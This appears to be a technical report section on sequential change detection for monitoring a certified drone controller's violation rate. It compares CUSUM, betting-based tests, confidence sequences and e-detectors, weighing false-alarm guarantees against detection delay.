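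A CUSUM designed for a jump in V from 0.01 to 0.15 would be faster, with a first-order delay of only 33 episodes. But its alarm would be evidence against V = 0.01, which the certificate does not guarantee. This CUSUM tests for deterioration and needs a measured baseline.

For a designer who wants to detect deterioration, setting the baseline too high can delay the alarm. In a simulation by Ross and colleagues, the rate rose from 0.1 to 0.2. A CUSUM designed for that rise needed 43.7 observations on average to detect it, while one designed for a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 needed 497. The second CUSUM's baseline was 0.2, so its alarms after the rise were as rare as false alarms, which it was designed to raise about every 500 observations. Alarms should be this rare in a monitor of the certificate's claim when the rate rises from 0.01 to 0.05, because the claim is still true. Ross and colleagues'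 own detector, which needs neither rate, took 55.6 observations when the rise came after 300 observations, but 163 when it came after only 50.

### Guessing q wrong

The designer has no data from after the drift, so q is a guess. The only harm from a wrong guess is a longer detection delay. The false-alarm guarantee still holds because, as Wu and Yang stress, the average factor at V = ε is 1 for any q.

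If the true rate after the drift is V, the average gain per episode is no longer D(q‖ε) but

D(V‖ε) − D(V‖q).

The second term is the penalty for the wrong guess. The gain is positive only if V exceeds a break-even rate between ε and q. This rate is 0.072 for q = 0.10, 0.092 for q = 0.15 and 0.146 for q = 0.30. The table gives expected delays, measured in episodes, for a threshold of 9.21. These delays allow for resets and overshoot.

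| V after the drift | q = 0.10 | q = 0.15 | q = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 410 | 480 | 1,200 |
| 0.15 | 160 | 124 | 160 |
| 0.30 | 55 | 37 | 28 |

Guessing q too low adds little delay. If V jumps to 0.30, a detector designed for 0.10 raises the alarm 27 episodes later than the best choice would. Guessing too high can add a long delay, because S then falls on average even after the drift, and only a chance cluster of violations can bring it to the threshold. A detector designed for 0.30 takes three times as long as necessary to detect V = 0.10. The running example, with q = 0.15, has the same problem when V is closer to ε. At V = 0.07 the certificate is false, but the alarm would take about 7,000 episodes.

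Wu and Yang bound the delay for large thresholds by ln A divided by the average gain. When the average gain is close to zero, this bound is loose at moderate thresholds. For V = 0.15 and q = 0.30, the bound is 1,002 episodes, six times the actual delay, because random fluctuations carry S to the threshold long before its average growth would.

A sensible default is to set q to the smallest rise that would justify an intervention, an option Wang and Xie mention. Larger rises then trigger alarms sooner. Small or gradual rises are slow to detect with any design.

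A designer who does not want to commit to one value of q can run several detectors side by side and act on the first alarm. Using three detectors, with q at 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30, requires storing only two more numbers than using one. Their Shiryaev–Roberts statistics together grow by three per episode on average while V equals ε, so raising each threshold from ln 10,000 to ln 30,000 (10.31) restores the guarantee for the group. The delays for the three rates in the table would then be at most about 465, 140 and 32 episodes, close to the best entry in each row.

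The generalised likelihood ratio estimates q from the record. For every possible starting point, it calculates the violation rate from there onward, then multiplies the divergence of that rate from ε by the number of episodes in that stretch to get the evidence. In the 16-flight record, the evidence is greatest when the stretch starts at flight 13. Three violations in those four flights give a rate of 0.75 and evidence of 6.79, compared with 3.18 for the CUSUM.

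This apparent gain is partly an illusion. A rate fitted to a handful of flights will often look high by chance, so the threshold must rise to compensate. If the detector considers only rates of 0.10 and above, a bound by Lorden would put the threshold near 15.9, though Bartroff and Tartakovsky, who give the bound, call it usually too pessimistic. The statistic also has no simple recursion in general, so the monitor has to revisit old starting points after every episode. Xie and colleagues call this a major drawback and describe versions that look back only over a limited window, but the computation is trivial when each flight gives one yes-or-no result. Adaptive CUSUMs avoid revisiting old starting points by estimating q from earlier episodes only, which keeps the one-line update.

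### When violations come in bunches

Dependence between episodes does more harm than a wrong q because it breaks the false-alarm guarantee. Suppose a drone makes five flights every afternoon, all in the same weather. On a random one in 20 afternoons, the weather causes every flight to violate the constraint, and on the rest no flight does. A randomly chosen flight still has a violation probability of 0.05, so the claim is true.

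A single bad afternoon now adds 5.49 to S, and a clean one subtracts 0.56. Two bad afternoons with up to three clean ones between them are enough to trigger an alarm. The average run length drops from about 300,000 flights to about 550, far below the guaranteed 10,000.

In principle, the remedy is to compute each factor from the probability of a violation given everything recorded so far. Xie and colleagues describe this generalised CUSUM, which remains first-order optimal under regularity conditions. But it requires a model of how one flight's outcome depends on the last, both before and after the drift, and the operator of a certified controller rarely has such a model. Monitoring only the first flight of each afternoon avoids the need for one and restores the guarantee if the weather on different afternoons is independent. The expected delay of 124 monitored flights then takes 124 afternoons,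 during which the drone makes 620 flights.

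## How can evidence be checked after every episode without inflating false alarms?

A CUSUM detector will eventually raise a false alarm, and its designer can control only how often false alarms occur. An operator who must ground a fleet after every alarm may prefer a bound on the probability of ever raising a false one, however long the monitor runs. Farid and colleagues' robot tests bounded the probability of a false alarm, but only for a single check of the data after a preset number of runs.

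### What repeated looks do to an ordinary test

Suppose that V is exactly 0.05, so the certificate's claim is true, and the operator applies an exact binomial test at the 5% level after every flight. A violation on the first flight has a p-value of 0.05, which is enough for an alarm. An alarm then requires two violations in total from the second flight to the seventh, and three from the eighth to the sixteenth. With these thresholds, the probability of a false alarm is 8.1% by flight 7 and 10.3% by flight 16. It exceeds 5% because the operator acts on the first test that rejects, even though each test alone has a false-alarm probability of at most 5%.

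The probability of a false alarm grows more slowly when successive tests share most of their data. Ten independent 5% tests would produce at least one false rejection about 40% of the time (Valentin, 2026, *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*), and overlapping tests would do so less often. The probability still approaches one, because endless testing includes infinitely many nearly independent tests: those after 100 flights, 10,000 flights, 1,000,000 flights and so on. At each of these, 99% of the record is new since the previous one, so the result hardly depends on earlier results, and the test has about a 5% chance of a false rejection.

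Podkopaev and Ramdas showed the effect in a simulation. They drew up to 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes with a true rate of 0.6 and used the normal approximation to compute a 90% lower limit on the rate. When they checked the limit once, at a sample size chosen beforehand, its error rate stayed within the permitted 10%. When they recomputed it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%. A limit based on betting, the method described below, stayed within 10% in both cases.

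An operator could instead divide α among the looks, for example giving look i the share 6α/(π²i²). These shares add up to α, so the overall guarantee holds. But with α at 0.01, the thousandth look would have to reach a significance level of 6 × 10⁻⁹. In the same simulation, this correction gave substantially looser limits than the betting limit. When the shares halved at each look, the limits did not tighten as data accumulated. Such corrections are wasteful because they treat every look as a fresh chance of error, although consecutive looks use almost the same data.

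### Betting against the certificate

A betting test replaces the p-value with the wealth of an imaginary gambler. The null hypothesis is the one that Timans and colleagues test: given everything recorded so far, the next episode contains a violation with probability at most ε. The gambler starts with wealth W = 1 and chooses a stake λ before each episode. Afterwards the monitor updates

W ← W × (1 + λ(Y − ε)),

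where Y is 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean episode. In the running example, a violation multiplies the wealth by 1 + 0.95λ and a clean episode by 1 − 0.05λ.

The stake must be at least 0 and less than 1/ε, which is 20 here. At a stake of 20, the gambler would lose everything on the first clean episode, and above 20 the gambler would end up in debt. With a negative stake, the gambler would win on clean episodes and could grow rich because V was below ε, which the null hypothesis allows.

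Let p be the probability of a violation in the next episode, given the record. Since the gambler has already fixed λ, the expected value of the next factor is

p(1 + λ(1 − ε)) + (1 − p)(1 − λε) = 1 + λ(p − ε).

If p is at most ε, this is at most 1. So no strategy can make wealth grow in expectation while the null hypothesis is true, even one that uses the whole past record to set its stakes. A nonnegative process that starts at one and has this property is called a test supermartingale.

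A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 turns this property into an alarm rule:

Pr[W ever reaches 1/α] ≤ α.

If the gambler stops as soon as wealth reaches 1/α, expected wealth is still at most 1. Every run that reaches the limit holds at least 1/α, so these runs have a total probability of at most α. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) describes this result as the sequential counterpart of Markov's inequality, which gives the same bound at a single time. For α = 0.01, the monitor raises an alarm when wealth reaches 100, and the operator can check after every flight for as long as the drone is in service.

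The proof doesn't require independent episodes. The probability p can change with the weather, wear or the outcome of earlier flights, as long as it never exceeds ε. If violations cluster, p can exceed ε at times even when the average rate is acceptable, so an operator who cares about the average should still enter only the first flight of each afternoon. The proof also works if Y is a score between 0 and 1, so the gambler can bet on the values of a learned certificate function instead of violations.

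Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) prove in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* that, for outcomes between 0 and 1 with a known conditional mean, every test supermartingale whose expected wealth stays constant is a product of this form. The designer therefore only has to choose how to set the stakes.

If V will be some known rate q, wealth grows fastest with the stake

λ = (q − ε) / (ε(1 − ε)).

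For q = 0.15 this is 2.105. A violation then multiplies wealth by 3 and a clean episode multiplies it by 0.895, the same factors as in the CUSUM example. The logarithm of wealth is the CUSUM sum without the resets. The 16-flight record in the previous section has four violations, so wealth ends at 21. This would trigger an alarm at α = 0.05, where the limit is 20, but not at α = 0.01. If V is 0.15 from the first flight, log wealth rises by 0.0703 per flight on average, and reaching 100 takes about 66 flights.

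Stakes can be too large. With λ = 10, a violation multiplies wealth by 10.5 and a clean flight halves it. At V = 0.15, expected wealth doubles with every flight, but log wealth falls by 0.24 per flight on average. A few extremely lucky runs account for the growth in expected wealth. In almost all others, the gambler soon loses nearly everything, and the monitor fails to detect that V is three times ε.

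### From one bet to a range of plausible rates

An alarm shows that V has exceeded 0.05 but not by how much. To find out, the monitor can run the same bet against every rate m between 0 and 1, replacing ε with m, and keep the rates for which wealth has never reached 1/α. If V is constant, one of these bets is against the true V, and by Ville's inequality the probability that its wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The true V therefore stays in the set of kept rates at all times with probability at least 1 − α, and a series of sets with this property is called a confidence sequence.

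The bets against wrong values of m should make money quickly, so that the set shrinks. This calls for a positive stake when V is above m and a negative one when it is below. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas split the starting wealth between the two directions. For yes-or-no outcomes, *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses an older rule, the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator. After k violations in n flights, it bets that the next violation has probability (k + ½)/(n + 1). Unless k or n − k is very small, wealth against m is then close to

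exp(n D(k/n‖m)) / √(πn/2),

where D is the divergence from the CUSUM section. The monitor keeps m while this is below 1/α. The table applies the rule to an invented record of 800 flights, with α at 0.05.

| Flights | Violations | Observed rate | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 0.160 | 0.021 | 0.453 |
| 50 | 6 | 0.120 | 0.024 | 0.314 |
| 100 | 11 | 0.110 | 0.034 | 0.241 |
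| 200 | 25 | 0.125 | 0.060 | 0.219 |
| 400 | 47 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| 800 | 97 | 0.121 | 0.084 | 0.167 |

After 100 flights, the observed rate is more than twice ε, but 0.05 is still inside the limits. By flight 200, the lower limit is above 0.05, so the operator has grounds for an alarm. An ordinary 95% interval for 97 violations in 800 flights would run from 0.099 to 0.144. The confidence sequence is nearly twice as wide because it has to remain valid when the operator checks it after every flight.

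The width of the range is about

2√(2v(ln(1/α) + ½ ln(πn/2)) / n), with v = V(1 − V).

It shrinks like √(ln n / n), slightly more slowly than the 1/√n of an ordinary interval. Four times as many flights roughly halve it, from 0.159 at flight 200 to 0.083 at flight 800 in the table. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that other stakes can achieve the best possible rate, √(ln ln n / n), but caution that the best long-run rate is not always the best choice in practice. The factor v matters more for a certificate, because v is small when violations are rare.

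All of this assumes that V is constant, or more exactly, that the probability of a violation given the past is always the same. *On the Tightness and Computational Tractability of Higher-Dimensional Confidence Sequences* (2026) also states this condition. If V varies, there is no single true value for the range to contain. But if the gambler uses only nonnegative stakes, then with probability at least 1 − α the lower limit never exceeds the highest violation probability that any flight has had, because the gambler still cannot expect to win by betting against that value.

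Another confidence sequence, the conjugate-mixture empirical-Bernstein sequence of Howard and colleagues, contains the running average of V even when V changes from flight to flight. Its width adjusts to the observed variance, and it has to be computed numerically. The designer therefore has to choose between a lower limit on V for the worst flight so far and a range for the average V over all flights so far, neither of which estimates V for the next flight.

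### The monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to test for deterioration. From a held-out sample of fixed size they compute U, an upper limit on the model's original risk. After each new observation or batch they compute L, a lower limit on its risk in operation, and they raise an alarm when

L > U + tolerance.

If the risk has risen by no more than the tolerance, the monitor can raise an alarm only if U is too low or L is too high. The probability that U is too low is at most δ_S, and the probability that L is ever too high during the monitor's life is at most δ_T. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most δ_S + δ_T.

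The main simulation used two overlapping classes of points in the plane, with 25% of the points in class 1, and the classifier that makes the fewest errors for that mix. It set the tolerance at 0.05 and varied the share of class 1 in operation from 10% to 90%. The paper's error formula gives an original error rate of 0.127, and the increase exceeds the tolerance once the share passes 44%. With 1,000 held-out points, U was about 0.025 above the estimated original risk, so with the tolerance added, L had to exceed that estimate by about 0.075 to raise an alarm.

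Each setting was repeated 250 times with up to 2,000 new observations. Alarms took fewer observations when the increase in error was larger. Betting-based limits gave the most alarms for increases beyond the tolerance and needed the fewest observations. However, the betting limit was generally tighter than the conjugate-mixture sequence only for small samples.

The next experiment raised the share of class 1 by ten percentage points every 200 observations, from 25% to 85%. Only the conjugate-mixture limit was valid here, and it consistently detected the increase in average risk. But the current error rate exceeded the tolerance after 400 observations, and the running average only after about 945. For the more than 500 observations in between, the classifier's error rate was above the tolerance while the test's null hypothesis was still true.

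The experiments on real images used models trained on clean pictures and tested on corrupted ones:

| Data | Monitored risk | Tolerance | Corruptions tried | Consistent alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-C, handwritten digits | wrong label | 0.10 | motion blur, shifted position, added zigzag | shifted position only |
| CIFAR-10-C, photographs | true label missing from the predicted set | 0.05 | three levels of fog | densest fog only |

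Clean digits showed no deterioration in 50 runs. Shifting the digit did the most damage of the three corruptions, although it is arguably the mildest to a human eye. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained five networks and found the same each time, which is enough to rule out a fluke. A monitor that ranked corruptions by how different the images looked could easily have got the order wrong.

These results are good evidence that the method separates harmless from damaging changes. They are weaker evidence of how quickly it detects a damaging change after long service. A certified controller may fly safely for thousands of episodes before anything changes, but in the image experiments the corruption was present from the first monitored picture, and in the gradual simulation the mix began to change after 200 observations.

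For a scenario certificate, ε can take the place of U + tolerance, because the certificate already bounds V at deployment. The alarm rule becomes

L > ε.

The false-alarm probability is at most α + β, as for any monitor of the claim, and β is a tiny part of that sum. If a total of 0.01 were instead split equally between U and L, the wealth limit for L would rise from 100 to 200, which would require about ten more flights at V = 0.15.

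The operator saves these flights and the validation sample, but the threshold can be far above the controller's real violation probability. Suppose the drone in the 800-flight record had failed in 10 of 1,000 validation flights, which gives the upper limit of 0.018 calculated earlier. With zero tolerance, the deterioration test would have raised an alarm by flight 25, when L was 0.021. The test of the certificate's claim would not have raised one until between flights 100 and 200.

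### Evidence lost before the change

The main weakness of a betting test is its memory. Suppose that V is 0.01 for the first 1,000 flights, and the gambler bets throughout on 0.15. Log wealth changes on average by

0.01 × 1.099 − 0.99 × 0.111 = −0.099 per flight,

so after 1,000 flights it has fallen by about 99. If V then rises to 0.15, log wealth gains 0.0703 per flight. It takes some 1,400 flights merely to return to where it began, and another 66 to reach the alarm limit. A CUSUM with the same factors and a threshold of ln 10,000, which resets at zero, would need about 124.

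Timans and colleagues derive a delay bound that also grows in proportion to the time before the change. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, study a detector that uses confidence sequences and raises an alarm when the current range no longer overlaps an earlier one. Its probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. But its delay grows in proportion to the time before the change for early changes, and roughly with the square root of that time for late ones, because new data must shift an average that the old data dominate. A monitor of the certificate's claim must instead wait for the average to rise past ε, so its delay keeps growing in proportion to the length of safe service, even when the change comes late.

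Adaptive stakes reduce the loss. Instead of betting on 0.15 throughout, the gambler can estimate the violation rate μ and variance σ² from earlier flights. Timans and colleagues use a formula that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggested,

λ = (μ − ε) / (σ² + (μ − ε)²),

but replace negative values with zero and cap the stake at half its maximum. While the observed rate is below ε, the gambler stakes nothing and wealth stays where it is. Ville's inequality still applies because each stake depends only on the past.

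After 1,000 flights at V = 0.01, such a gambler still has wealth close to 1. But the average over the whole record includes all those safe flights, so when V rises to 0.15, it takes another 400 flights to pass 0.05. The stake stays at zero until then and is small at first afterwards. Estimating μ and σ² from a sliding window, such as the latest 100 flights, brings the stake above zero after about 29 flights. The table compares the three strategies in the running example, with an alarm at wealth 100. The delays are rough estimates from average growth.

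| How the gambler sets the stake | Log wealth after 1,000 safe flights | Flights from the rise to the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bet on 0.15 | −99 | 1,480 |
| Adaptive, from the whole record | about 0 | 700 |
| Adaptive, from the latest 100 flights | about 0 | 150 |

The adaptive formula sets the bet too low when violations are rare. Even with a correct estimate of 0.15, it bets 0.73 when the best value is 2.1, so log wealth grows a third more slowly than it could.

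Timans and colleagues tested adaptive betting on a stream of photographs mixed with pictures of house numbers. The share of these outliers rose by five percentage points every 200 steps, and the monitor had to detect when a filter's error rate exceeded 0.1. They compared it with a naive monitor, which raises an alarm whenever the running average passes 0.1, and with other tests that have a false-alarm guarantee. The naive monitor raised too many false alarms, while the guaranteed tests all stayed within their false-alarm limits but took longer to respond. Adaptive betting offered the best compromise among the guaranteed tests. On satellite images whose content changed over the years, it again had the shortest delays of those tests.

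A chance cluster of violations can dominate a short window, and Timans and colleagues warn that such misleading recent data make false alarms more likely. If the monitor uses the window only to set the stakes, the probability of ever raising a false alarm remains at most α, and a misleading cluster just reduces the gambler's wealth. If the monitor also drops old factors from the wealth, Ville's inequality no longer applies. Restarting the bet at successive dates also removes old losses, but the guarantee is then usually on the average run length rather than on the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

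## How much detection delay does a false-alarm guarantee cost?

A monitor can bound the probability of ever raising a false alarm by α, or it can give the weaker guarantee that the average time to a false alarm (the average run length) is at least A. This choice and the value of α or A largely determine how long an operator waits to learn that a certificate has failed.

Suppose that 100 drones each fly 10,000 times and V stays at 0.05 throughout. If each monitor has a lifetime false-alarm probability of 0.01, on average at most one drone will ever raise a false alarm. If each monitor instead has a true average run length of 10,000 flights, with roughly exponential waiting times, about 63 drones will have raised one by the end.

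An average run length can also hide a high chance of an early false alarm. For example, a monitor might raise an alarm on the first flight with probability one half and otherwise wait until flight 20,000. Its average run length is just over 10,000 flights, yet half of its users get a false alarm immediately. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, studies exactly which monitors have this defect, and the construction he builds on does not have it.

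### A new bet before every episode

In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023) turn any betting test into a change detector. Before every episode, a new gambler joins with wealth 1 and bets from then on. The monitor raises an alarm when the gamblers' total wealth, M, reaches A. Gamblers who joined during safe service may have lost nearly everything, but their losses do not reduce the wealth of those who join when the drift begins.

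If all the gamblers bet in the same way, one number is enough:

M ← (M + 1) × factor.

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts detector described earlier. Tracking only the richest gambler's wealth gives CUSUM. The general method requires only that each gambler's wealth be an e-process, meaning that its expected value is at most one at every stopping time when the null hypothesis is true. It does not require likelihood ratios or independent episodes.

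The run-length guarantee follows much as it did for Shiryaev–Roberts. If the alarm comes in episode τ, then τ gamblers have joined by that time. While the null hypothesis is true, each can expect a wealth of at most 1 at the alarm, given the record at the moment of joining, so

E[M at the alarm] ≤ E[τ].

An e-detector is a nonnegative process whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of episodes up to that time. Its value at the alarm is at least A, so the expected number of episodes until the alarm, E[τ], is at least A.

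That definition also rules out the monitor with the bad first day. Suppose that the operator stops at the alarm or after m episodes, whichever comes first. The expected total is then at most m. In every run that has raised an alarm, the total is at least A, so

Pr[false alarm within m episodes] ≤ m/A.

If A is 10,000, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1% in the first 100 flights and at most 10% in the first 1,000.

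A violation monitor can keep the betting test's null hypothesis, which allows V to vary with the weather as long as it never exceeds ε. Shin and colleagues illustrate this with the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose form varied from season to season. They monitored the team's points margin per game from 2010 to 2018 for a rise in the average from −1 or less to more than 1, with a guaranteed run length of 1,000 games. The only other assumption was that no margin exceeded 80 points. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned.

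Their recipe also comes with a bound on the delay that holds for any A, not only for large ones. If episodes after the change are independent and have the same V, the worst-case expected delay is at most

ln A / g + s²/g² + 1,

where g and s² are the mean and variance of the change in one gambler's log wealth per episode. For a jump from 0.05 to 0.15, g is 0.0703 and s² is 0.187, which gives 170 episodes. The first term alone is the first-order delay of 131. A designer who knows only that V will end up between 0.10 and 0.30 can average several e-detectors with different bets, because an average of e-detectors is itself an e-detector. The corresponding bound for a jump to 0.15 is then about 236.

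Shin and colleagues recommend summing the gamblers' wealth rather than tracking only the richest gambler, unless the designer can calculate a lower threshold for that gambler's wealth. When the thresholds are equal, the sum crosses its threshold sooner, and the gap is largest when V rises only slightly.

### Whether other detectors could do better

E-detectors might be one convenient family among many, with faster monitors outside it. Ramdas settles this for one form of the guarantee. For an e-detector, the bound m/A holds even if the monitoring period depends on the record:

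Pr[false alarm by the end of monitoring] ≤ expected length of monitoring / A.

For example, an operator may retire each drone when its repair bills become too high. If drones last 2,000 flights on average and A is 10,000, at most one in five raises a false alarm in its lifetime, whatever the retirement rule. Ramdas also proves the converse, that every monitor that satisfies this bound for all such periods is an e-detector with an alarm threshold.

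Monitors that guarantee only the average run length form a larger class. They correspond to "weak" e-detectors, whose defining inequality has to hold only at the process's own alarm times. Some of them react faster at first. Ramdas gives an example with normally distributed data in which a simple control chart is more likely to catch a change on the first observation than any e-detector with the same run length, but its worst-case delay after a miss is correspondingly longer. Weak e-detectors are also harder to combine, because the average of two is not always a weak e-detector. An operator who does not want false alarms to be concentrated in the first weeks therefore has no reason to consider anything other than ordinary e-detectors.

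The same theory applies if the monitor uses only audited flights, meaning those that an external tracking system has checked. Ramdas's version with an "exposure clock" counts only these flights. At one audit per ten flights, 1,000 flights include about 100 audits, so the probability of a false alarm during those 1,000 flights is at most about 1% instead of 10%. The detection delay is also measured in audits, so a delay of 131 audits lasts about 1,310 flights.

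### A false-alarm limit for the whole service life

An operator who wants to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm can still start a gambler before every episode, but the gamblers must share a single unit of starting wealth. The gambler who joins before episode n gets a share πₙ, and the shares add up to at most one. The update becomes

M ← (M + πₙ) × factor,

with an alarm at 1/α. Expected total wealth is now at most one at every stopping time, so the total is an e-process and Ville's argument limits the lifetime false-alarm probability to α.

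The cost depends on when the change comes. The gambler who joins at the change starts with πₙ instead of 1 and must make up the difference, so the first-order delay is

(ln(1/α) + ln(1/πₙ)) / D.

Here D is the divergence of the new violation rate from ε, as in the CUSUM formula. The infinitely many shares must add up to at most one unit, so late gamblers get very little. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) uses shares proportional to 1/(n(1 + ln n)²), which shrink only slightly faster than 1/n. The delay then grows roughly with the logarithm of the change time.

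The table compares three monitors for a drone that flies safely at V = 0.01 until V jumps to 0.15. All the gamblers bet on 0.15. The delays are first-order approximations.

| Safe flights before the jump | Run length 10,000 | α = 0.01, one gambler from the first flight | α = 0.01, starting wealth shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 131 | 66 | 73 |
| 100 | 131 | 210 | 190 |
| 1,000 | 131 | 1,480 | 230 |
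| 10,000 | 131 | 14,200 | 270 |

Sharing delays detection by seven flights if the drift is there from the start. If the drift begins after 10,000 safe flights, sharing shortens the delay by almost 14,000 flights. Detecting the jump then takes about twice as long under the lifetime guarantee as under the run-length guarantee, which is a modest increase if each false alarm grounds a fleet.

An operator who knows roughly when the controller will be retired can do better still, because a large enough run length A gives a false-alarm guarantee for the whole service life. For a service life of 10,000 flights, the bound m/A with A at 1,000,000 limits the probability of a false alarm during that life to 0.01. The monitor's first-order delay is then 13.8/0.0703, or 197 flights, whenever the jump comes. Multiplying A by 100 adds only 66 flights to the delay.

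### Comparing recent flights with earlier ones

The detectors above test the certificate's claim against a fixed limit. Two other constructions need no limit because they compare parts of the flight record with each other. Shekhar and Ramdas build theirs from confidence sequences. Their forward-only detector, whose delay grows with the length of safe service, uses a range for V computed from the first flight onwards. The improved version adds a second range after every flight, computed from the newest flight backwards. Old flights dominate the forward range while new flights shape the backward one, so the ranges move apart after a change, and the detector raises an alarm when they no longer overlap.

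With each sequence at error level α, the average run length is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2. The forward sequence is wrong at some time with probability at most α, and each new backward sequence adds at most α, so the probability of a false alarm within m episodes is at most (m + 1)α. This gives a lower bound of about 1/(2α) on the average run length. To guarantee an average run length of 10,000, α has to be about 0.00005.

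In return, the bound on the expected delay does not grow when the change comes later. If V before the change is known, the delay is at most about three times the number of flights it takes for the backward range to become narrower than the change. If it is unknown, there must first be enough flights before the change to estimate it precisely, and the bound holds only when the forward sequence is correct. In a simulation with normally distributed data, the mean rose from 0 to 0.4 after 800 observations. In the trial that Shekhar and Ramdas plot, the alarm came 464 observations later, at observation 1,264.

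They also describe a one-sided version for harmful shifts, which raises an alarm when the backward lower limit exceeds the forward upper limit. In a violation monitor, this tests for deterioration against the early service record. With the confidence sequence from the previous section, the forward upper limit is about 0.036 after 10 violations in the first 1,000 flights, and about 0.016 after 100 violations in 10,000 flights. If V then jumps to 0.15, the alarm takes roughly 120 flights in the first case and 60 in the second. Comparing the backward lower limit with 0.05 instead would take about 180 flights.

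The method also estimates when the change happened and how large it was. These estimates are not guaranteed, though they were accurate in several of the simulations. Every flight requires a new backward sequence, and the added computation matters for images or long sensor traces but hardly for a list of yes-or-no outcomes.

Saha and Ramdas reach a similar goal with "non-partitioned" e-detectors. Unlike earlier e-detectors, these don't require the designer to say in advance which distributions count as normal and which as changed. For a violation monitor, the null hypothesis would be that V has stayed constant at some unspecified value. The monitor runs one e-detector for each possible constant and raises an alarm only when the smallest of their totals reaches A, that is, when no constant rate fits the whole record. Both the run-length guarantee and the bound m/A still hold.

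Under suitable conditions, the delay is, to first order, as short as if the designer had known both rates. For a rise from 0.01 to 0.15 at A = 10,000, the delay is 33 flights, compared with 131 for a monitor of the claim. The result assumes that the safe period is long compared with ln A, so that the change monitor can estimate the old rate from the record. The change monitor would also raise an alarm if V fell, and it would not detect a controller whose V had been 0.06 since the first day, so it can supplement a test of the certificate's claim but not replace it.

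If every constant rate is allowed, a lifetime false-alarm guarantee makes the expected detection delay infinite. The monitor must then have probability at least 1 − α of never raising an alarm when V = 0.15 from the first flight. Under that hypothesis, a record of 1,000 safe flights followed by flights at 0.15 is extremely improbable but still possible, so the monitor has some chance, however small, of never raising an alarm after a real change. Saha and Ramdas bound the delay with high probability instead. The problem does not arise for a monitor of the claim V ≤ 0.05, because its guarantee does not have to cover a rate of 0.15.

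### Which changes are detectable at all

There are changes that no monitor can detect reliably. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) gives the exact condition for detectability when observations are independent, with one distribution before the change and another after it. There must be a countable list of events, each determined by a fixed number of observations, such that every change to be detected makes at least one of them more probable than any permitted distribution does. If such a list exists, some detector has average run length at least A, false-alarm probability at most m/A within m episodes, and a worst-case delay that grows in proportion to ln A. If no such list exists, no family of detectors has all three properties.

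A monitor of the certificate's claim passes this test with a list containing only the event "the next episode contains a violation". The event's probability is at most 0.05 while the claim is true and higher once it is false. The monitor can therefore detect every lasting rise of V above ε, provided that the log records violations correctly. For yes-or-no outcomes, the paper's sharper results also imply that a single e-detector can attain the first-order delay ln A / D for every V above ε as A grows. Not knowing the new rate therefore adds no delay to first order, although it does add some at any particular A.

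The condition fails if the monitor measures only quantities whose distribution has not changed, such as the outdoor temperature at the heating plant with fouled pipes. The fouling makes no event in the temperature log more probable, so a better algorithm would not help.

Ramdas also shows why the condition needs the bound m/A. He constructs a case in which evidence against the null hypothesis cannot grow at any steady rate, yet a monitor with an average run length between A and A + 2 has a worst-case delay of at most two observations. Without that bound, a monitor can meet a run-length guarantee in ways that have little to do with gathering evidence.

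A detectable change can still take a long time to detect. At V = 0.0501, the certificate is false, but each flight adds only about one ten-millionth of a unit to log wealth. An alarm could distinguish this rate from 0.05 only if its average run length were well above ten million flights. The delay has a uniform limit only if the designer sets a smallest rise worth detecting, such as from 0.05 to 0.10.

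### Small rises and rare violations

The table gives delays for several rises at A = 10,000. The second column uses the first-order formula, which also roughly gives the delay of a CUSUM with threshold ln A designed for that rise. The last column approximates the delay of the summed e-detector with threshold A, starting from zero.

| V before → after | First-order delay | Violations in that time | Summed e-detector |
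|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 → 0.15 | 131 | 20 | 90 |
| 0.05 → 0.10 | 446 | 45 | 240 |
| 0.05 → 0.06 | 9,300 | 560 | 2,000 |
| 0.001 → 0.003 | 7,100 | 21 | 1,900 |

The formula is an approximation for large A, and 10,000 is too small for it to be reliable for a rise from 0.05 to 0.06. Whether A is large enough depends on A × D, the evidence that a drifted controller would produce over one run length, which is about 700 units for the rise to 0.15 but only 10 for the rise to 0.06. So although the formula gives a detection delay for the smaller rise almost as long as the guaranteed time between false alarms, this does not show that a CUSUM designed this way would be useless for detecting it.

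The summed detector does much better here. When evidence accumulates slowly, hundreds of gamblers who joined at about the time of the change all build up wealth, and their total is far larger than the wealth of the richest. CUSUM uses only the richest gambler's wealth, so its threshold is much too cautious, and its true run length in the third row is more than ten million flights. Lowering the threshold until the true run length is 10,000 flights gives a delay of about 1,650 flights. Lowering it this way is safe for a violation monitor because V = ε is the worst permitted case.

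Even a delay of 2,000 flights is long, about a fifth of the time between false alarms. But V = 0.06 does little harm over those flights, since the drone would violate its constraint about 120 times and the certificate allows 100.

Rare violations cause a different problem. If V rises from ε to rε and both rates are small, the divergence is close to

D ≈ ε(r ln r − r + 1).

Multiplying the first-order delay by the new rate rε gives the expected number of violations before the alarm, and ε cancels:

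violations before the alarm ≈ r ln A / (r ln r − r + 1).

At A = 10,000, detection takes about 48 violations if the violation rate doubles, 21 if it triples and 7 if it rises tenfold. Almost all the evidence comes from violations, and the number needed depends on the ratio of the new rate to the old one. Rarer violations take longer to collect, so the failure of a stricter certificate takes longer to detect. A tripling from 0.05 takes 131 episodes to detect, a tripling from 0.001 takes 7,100 and a tripling from one in 100,000 takes about 710,000.

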